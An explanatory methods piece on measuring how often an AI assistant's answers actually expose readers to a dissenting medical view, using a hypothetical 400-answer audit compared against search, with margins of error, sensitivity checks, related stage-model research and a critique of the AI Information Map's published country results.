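The auditor writes 40 phrasings of the question. Half are neutral ("Should I have this scan?") and half ask about harms ("Can this scan do more harm than good?"). The auditor shuffles the phrasings, because Sielinski suspects that results can drift within a batch when similar questions follow one another, and then submits each phrasing ten times, spread over ten days, to the consumer version of one assistant.

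| Stage | Answers | Share of all answers | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 400 | 100% | |
| Cite the dissenting study | 160 | 40% | 40% |
| State the dissenting view | 100 | 25% | 62.5% |
| State it in the default display | 60 | 15% | 60% |
| Reader reads the statement | 30 | 7.5% | 50% |

The last row comes from a separate study of 60 people, each shown one of the 60 answers that displayed the view. Eye tracking showed that 30 people looked at the passage long enough to read it. Since the assistant always answers, the exposure formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 7.5%.

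All 100 answers that state the view also cite the study, so citation fits neatly into the chain in this example, though it often won't in a real audit.

### Compared with ordinary search

The auditor also submits the 40 phrasings to a search engine, with any AI summary hidden. A page arguing the dissenting view appears in the top ten results for 28 of the phrasings, or 70%. In a second reader study, 300 people each use one of those 28 results pages, and 24 people (8%) read the view, either on the dissenting page or in its snippet. Effective exposure through search is therefore 0.70 × 0.08, or 5.6%.

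Search does better on availability, since it lists a dissenting page for 70% of questions while the assistant cites the study in 40% of answers. An auditor who only counted sources would therefore have picked search, even though the assistant has the higher estimated exposure, at 7.5% against 5.6%.

The 8% may be too high. In Pew's data on real searches, people clicked on a result on only 15% of the pages without an AI Overview. To reach 8%, more than half of those clicks would have to go to the dissenting page, unless many people read the view in the snippet.

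### How much the sampling error allows

The 60 answers that display the view come from 14 of the 40 phrasings. Two phrasings produce it in all ten runs, two in six runs, four in four runs and six in two runs. The other 26 never produce it. The within-question correlation is therefore about 0.5, so the 400 answers again give about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the display rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

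The reading rate is uncertain too, with a margin of 13 points around 50%. To combine the two, the auditor expresses each standard error as a share of its estimate, then adds the squares:

√[(4.2/15)² + (6.5/50)²] = 0.31

The standard error of the exposure estimate is therefore 31% of 7.5%, or 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 4.5 points and a range of roughly 3% to 12%.

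The same calculation for search gives about 3% to 8%. The difference between the two systems is 1.9 points in the assistant's favour, with a margin of 5.1. The audit can't rank them, because the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in search's favour to 7 points in the assistant's. Shrinking the margin to 1.9 points would take about seven times as many phrasings and readers. These margins treat the two systems' errors as unrelated, although both systems received the same phrasings. A bootstrap that resamples whole phrasings would account for the shared phrasings.

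The result against the target is much clearer. The assistant states the view in 25% of answers, which is 70 points below the 95% target, and the margin of error is only about 10 points.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) give some support in *Ask Again* for treating the phrasing, not the answer, as the unit. They ran 200 prompts 50 times each on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with the location set to Germany and then to the United States. About two-thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were came from differences between prompts, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. They compared lists of recommended items rather than statements of a view, so an auditor still has to calculate the correlation from the audit's own answers. Prompts written by researchers also gave more stable answers than the other prompts, so an assistant may look more consistent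 on the auditor's 40 phrasings than it is for real users.

All 40 phrasings also concern a single scan, so the range of 3% to 12% applies only to people asking about that scan.

### Which assumption decides the result

Of the 60 answers that display the view, 20 explain it, 25 only mention it and 15 dismiss it. The main estimate counts all of them. The auditor recalculates it under other assumptions:

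| What changes | Assistant | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main estimate) | 7.5% | 5.6% |
| 25% of the assistant's readers read the passage | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| 75% of them read it | 11.3% | 5.6% |
| 4% of searchers read the view, not 8% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Dismissals don't count | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Only explanations count | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 80% of people ask neutrally, not 50% | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The assistant falls behind search if fewer than 37% of readers read the passage. The range from the reader study also starts at 37%, so a tie is just possible. The coding rule makes more difference. Counting only explanations cuts the assistant's figure by two-thirds without any new data, but doesn't change the search figure, because the dissenting page explains its own position. Without a reader study, the auditor could have defended any reading rate from 25% to 75%, and that choice would have affected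 the result most.

The last row depends on the mix of questions people ask. The dissenting view reaches 3% of people who ask the assistant neutrally and 12% of those who ask about harms. For search, the figures are 4.8% and 6.4%. Search therefore reaches a larger share of people overall if more than about 76% of them ask neutrally.

Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, states that when two systems are scored with the same weights, changing those weights can reverse their ranking only if each system does better on some type of question. Changing the weights can have a large effect on results from real data. Using the rates that Grossman and colleagues published for three sets of queries, Martinez calculated that AI answers appeared for 39.7% of queries under one set of weights and 70.5% under another.

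Martinez also points out that if a language model does the coding, rewording its instructions can change the scores of identical answers. The auditor should therefore keep the 400 answers and have the model score them again with a second version of the instructions.

### The largest loss and how to test it

Most of the loss occurs before the view reaches the text, since 240 of the 400 answers never cite the study. The rates multiply, so the auditor can estimate what repairing each stage would achieve if the others stayed the same:

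- If every answer cited the study, exposure would rise to 18.8%.
- If every reader read the displayed statement, it would rise to 15%.
- If no statement were behind a panel, it would rise to 12.5%.
- If every answer that cited the study stated the view, it would rise to 12%.

The first figure is probably too high, because answers that cite the study only after some intervention may make less use of it than answers that already cited it.

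Adding the study to the documents the model normally receives would show how much of this loss occurs because the model never receives the study.

To find out why the model states the view less often when questions are neutral than when they ask about harms, the auditor gives it a neutral question together with the documents it retrieved for a question about harms. If it now states the view as often as it does for questions about harms, the neutral wording was leading the model to search for the wrong things. If it still rarely states the view, the wording affects how the model writes the answer.

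### A stage model fitted to real answers

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) models a similar chain for brands, using 34,960 GPT and Gemini answers from June to September 2026. The answers cover 75 projects at Aiso, a company that makes software for measuring visibility in AI search. None of the questions named the brand its project was tracking. Tannenbaum founded and runs Aiso. The raw data is private, so nobody else can refit the model.

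The share of answers that mentioned the brand depended heavily on what the engine had searched for and which sources it listed:

| What the engine's searches and sources contained | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the brand's name nor its website | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| The brand's website among the sources | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| The brand's name in a search | 64.4% | 84.8% |
| Both | 91.4% | 100% |

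The third row covers only 59 GPT answers and 33 Gemini answers. The first row has low rates, but most answers fall into it, so it accounts for about 30% of GPT's mentions and 19% of Gemini's.

The fitted equation, with separate coefficients for each engine, is:

logit P(mention) = α + β × logit(history) + γE + δF + θX

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). *History* equals (mentions + 0.1) / (runs + 2), counted over earlier runs of the same question, so three mentions in eight runs give 31%. E is 1 if the brand's website is among the sources, F is 1 if the engine's searches name the brand, and X describes the type of request. For GPT, having the website among the sources multiplies the odds of a mention by 14.7, so a 5% chance becomes about 44%.

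Tannenbaum fitted the model to the earliest 70% of the repeated runs and tested it on the rest. The model gave the answer that mentioned the brand a higher probability than the answer that didn't in 96.3% of pairs for GPT and 94.2% for Gemini. Using history alone, the figures were 93.7% and 91.7%, so most of this accuracy comes from brands continuing to appear where they had appeared before. The test is also easier than forecasting, because E and F come from the same answer whose content the model predicts.

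Repeated runs of the same question give better evidence about sources. In runs where the engine didn't search for the brand by name, GPT mentioned the brand 40 percentage points more often when the brand's website was among the sources, and Gemini 49 points more often. Lasting differences between brands can't explain these gaps. But the engine might have listed the website because it was already going to recommend the brand, and Tannenbaum accepts that the data can't show which came first.

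#### What carries over to evidence

The structure carries over well. An auditor can record the searches, sources and statements in each run, compare runs of the same phrasing, and test the fitted model on later answers. Tannenbaum's simplified formula also has a place for views that the model states from memory:

P(statement) ≈ P₀ + (1 − P₀) × P(source appears) × P(statement if it appears)

In the hypothetical audit, P₀ is zero, so the total is 0.40 × 0.625, or 25%. If the assistant also had a 3% chance of stating the view from memory in any answer, the total would be about 27%.

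The coefficients for brands don't apply to dissenting views. Software can find a brand by its name, but an answer can state a dissenting view in many ways, and an answer that names the study may reject it. A brand has its own website, while an answer may take a study's result from a news report or a review. Models' training also covers large brands well. In 40 ChatGPT answers without citations, one established company appeared 30 times and the smaller organisation that Tannenbaum was studying never appeared. A single follow-up study is probably more like the smaller organisation.

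ChatGPT may also search less often for questions about evidence than for commercial ones. In a separate sample, records showed searches for 18 of 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and some searches may have gone unrecorded. The coefficients may not last even for brands, because models differ in how often they mention the brand without either signal. GPT-5 nano did so in 1.8% of answers and GPT-5.4 in 6.3%.

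The model also stops when the answer names the brand. An exposure audit has to add the display and reading rates itself.

### A one-page report

A short standard form makes it harder to publish the 40% without the 7.5%. The entries here are for the hypothetical audit:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | 40 phrasings of one screening question, 20 neutral and 20 about harms, 10 runs each; full list attached |
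| Dates | First and last day of collection, with the date of every answer in the data file |
| Product version | Consumer website, free tier, new account with memory off; model name, language and country |
| Reference set | Two views (80% and 20% of specialists) and the follow-up study; date of completion |
| Target | At least 95% of answers state the dissenting view |
| Stage rates | Of 400 answers, 160 cite the study, 100 state the view and 60 display it; 30 of 60 readers read it |
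| Effective exposure | 7.5% of answer views (95% interval 3% to 12%) |
| Baseline | Search, 5.6% (3% to 8%); difference 1.9 points (−3 to +7), so no ranking |
| Coder agreement | Two people coded 120 answers; kappa 0.87; they agreed on 30 of the 36 that either marked as stating the view |
| Other assumptions | 2.5% if only explanations count; 4.8% if 80% of people ask neutrally |
| Not observed | Pages retrieved but not cited; how often real users open the panel |
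| Funding and data | Who paid, and where to find the answers and codes |

Each assistant needs its own form. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found 14 prompts for which one engine almost always listed an item first and another engine never listed it, and they recommend reporting results separately for each engine.

For the "not observed" entry, the auditor could use the three levels of observability in *Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026). Outsiders can observe interfaces and source attribution now, and can partly observe commercial partnerships and which models a product depends on. They can observe very little of training data, internal alignment processes or confidential contracts.

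### What the AI Pluralism Monitor publishes

One project already publishes some of this information for news. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* tracks the sources that AI systems use when they answer questions about a country. It began releasing country databases in June 2026 under its earlier name, the *AI Pluralism Monitor*. Results are available for Hungary, Romania and Spain, out of ten countries planned for the first phase.

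The *AI Information Map*'s Hungary page would fill in the first few rows of the form fairly well. It covers 20 questions, put in English and Hungarian to the free versions of ten assistants between June 2025 and April 2026, with further checks in June and July. It doesn't list model versions, which matters because products can change a lot in ten months.

The page describes an archive of about 320,000 answers, but the results come from only 400 coded ones, one per question, assistant and language, or 40 per assistant. The published method doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 400, and the page gives no confidence intervals or figures for coder agreement. DeepSeek, for example, showed no links in 17 of its 40 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 58%.

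The Romania page reports only percentages, which makes this kind of check impossible. ChatGPT's six leading sources there each have 7.1% of its citations. One citation out of 14 would give that figure, so the whole ranking may be based on only 14 citations. The centre warns that ChatGPT's shares are volatile because it showed few sources, but publishing the counts would let readers judge for themselves.

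The larger difference is that the project's baseline for each country is a list of news outlets, not views. The researchers plan to assess accuracy and produce an indicator of pluralism, but the Hungary results don't measure whether answers were accurate, balanced or complete. In the hypothetical audit, the equivalent would be to stop after counting the 160 answers that cite the study.

An exposure audit could still use the project's method of coding sources, which records whether an assistant used a source, recommended it, advised caution or linked it to disinformation. The news site Index.hu was the tenth most-used source on Hungary, yet 15 of assistants' 17 judgements of it were warnings. Those warnings appeared mostly in answers to questions about which sources to trust, so someone asking about the news could get an answer based on Index.hu without seeing a warning. Coding the follow-up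 study's role in each answer would show whether an assistant is similarly inconsistent, citing the study for background in one answer and calling it unreliable in another.
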